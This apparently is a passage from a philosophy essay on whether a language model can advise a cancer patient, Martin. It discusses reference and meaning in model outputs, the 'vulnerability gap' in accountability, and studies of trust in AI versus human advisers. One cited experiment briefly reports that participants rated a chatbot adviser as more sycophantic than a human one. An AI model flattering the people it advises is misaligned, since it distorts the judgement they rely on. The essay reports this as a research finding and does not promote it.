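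The reply is that good advice requires only that the adviser reliably track what matters to the person, so that the advice changes when something important to Martin changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. Researchers could test this by describing his case to a model with and without his sleepless nights, and then varying the surgeon's fee. Doctors could take the same test. If the model did as well as good doctors in a wide enough range of cases, Martin would have no reason to expect worse advice from it.

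The objector can answer that a caring doctor also notices things nobody told her to look for, such as Martin's wife answering all the questions for him. This is a good point, but researchers could test it the same way, by including such details in some of the cases.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether language models' words refer to anything. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, though Gödel did. If Luke repeats this in a text message, he has said something false *about Peano*, even though he knows almost nothing about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name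 goes back to Peano. A model's words might borrow their reference from human use in the same way.

But the philosopher Saul Kripke thought that borrowing a name's reference in this way requires an intention to refer to the same thing. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since young children manage it, and they leave open whether a model could have it.

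Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a language model writes has no meaning. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is a weak reason, because it holds only for the first step in processing, and later steps take account of the surrounding words. They also argue that models learn only to predict text, and so never intend to communicate anything.

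Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's output, because they supply a meaning themselves. By the same reasoning, even if a model borrows no stakes, Martin can read its answer with his own stakes in mind and learn from it.

The comparison is limited because Luke can refer to Peano while being wrong about him, but an adviser who is wrong about what matters to Martin is no use. A history of human use may be enough for a word to refer, but it isn't enough for good advice. A photocopier is a better comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of a book keeps its meaning, provided the machine doesn't garble the text. A photocopied leaflet by former patients also passes on their concerns, though the copier cares about nothing. A model changes what it passes on far more than a copier does, so Martin needs to know how much it gets wrong.

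### Someone to answer for it

Suppose Martin follows the advice to wait, and the cancer spreads. If the advice came from his doctor, he can ask her why she gave it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that he loses something important if the advice came from a machine.

Philosophers often say that AI creates a "responsibility gap" because nobody fully understands or controls what it will do. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often don't understand their own decisions either. A clinician who misses a diagnosis may have no idea why, but she and her patient know she has to answer for it. In their view, people blame one another partly to make each other more responsible in future. This works because the person who did the harm is vulnerable too, and can feel shame or lose other people's trust.

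A machine can't feel any of this. The people behind it can, but usually so many of them have a small part in the result that none has to face the patient. Vallor and Vierkant call this the "vulnerability gap".

They imagine a patient who sends his test results to an automated system, and a wrong diagnosis leaves him permanently disabled. The only medical professional involved checks samples of the system's results and has never met the patient. Then they change the example so that the professional who receives the diagnosis also invented the system, built it and runs it alone. She may not understand the error any better, but now she is clearly the one who must answer for it.

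The diagnosis could be the same in both versions. So the vulnerability gap can open or close without changing the quality of the advice, and the argument is about an adviser's standing rather than her wisdom. Its one connection with wisdom is Vallor and Vierkant's view that a patient's pain at being let down may make a clinician more discerning, which would make vulnerability one way to *acquire* good judgement. Engineers can also correct a system by studying its errors, though Vallor and Vierkant would say that this produces a better tool and not a more responsible agent.

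Vulnerability alone doesn't give someone standing. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline employee facing a stranded passenger. His anger can hurt her, but she didn't cancel the flight and can't rebook him, so it would be unfair to blame her. To have standing, an adviser must have had some control over the advice or be able to do something about the result. She doesn't have to be mortal, since an immortal doctor could also be ashamed of her mistake and lose her licence.

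Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions Christian List, who thinks that AI systems might be responsible in the way organisations are. But an organisation can lose money or its licence to operate, and it is unclear what a language model would lose.

Martin has two reasons to want an adviser who must answer to him. Someone who will have to face him has a motive to be careful, which is some evidence that her advice is good. A long record of good results would be better evidence, and a model could have one. But he may also want someone who will explain, apologise and help to put things right, and a good record is no substitute for that.

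### Trusting an adviser who bears no consequences

Patients seem to want this. In a Norwegian study, *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, participants wanted a second opinion from a health professional when an AI had assessed a case, partly because a human is easier to hold accountable. A patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of many such studies, said of the doctor, "you're his responsibility", and called the AI "just a tool".

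Experiments outside medicine give a different impression. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, more rational and more sycophantic than the human adviser. Donations were about the same in all three groups, so the higher trust doesn't seem to have given the chatbot more influence.

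People may not distinguish sharply between human and AI advisers when they assign responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged how responsible an adviser was for a choice that somebody else had made on its advice. Human advisers scored 37.8 on average and AI advisers 35.7 when the choice was selfish, and 37.5 and 35.0 when it was generous. These differences are very small, given that an AI adviser has no reputation to lose and can't be sued.

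These findings may not conflict with what patients say. A man who has lost his chance of a cure may badly want someone to hold responsible, while a poor decision about a donation gives people much less reason to want that. The patients were also describing what they would like, whereas the experiments recorded how people rated or used advice they had received. Researchers could test whether patients follow the same AI advice more often when a named doctor takes responsibility for it.

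The Norwegian patients' preferred arrangement is sensible for Martin. The model can help work out what matters to him, and his doctor can check its advice and answer for it. She has to be free to overrule the model, or she will be in the same position as the airline employee. Martin and his doctor also have to agree that she is responsible. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds doctors responsible when AI-assisted care does harm, but doctors more often point to the developers and institutions. Martin should ask his doctor who she thinks is responsible before he decides about the operation.
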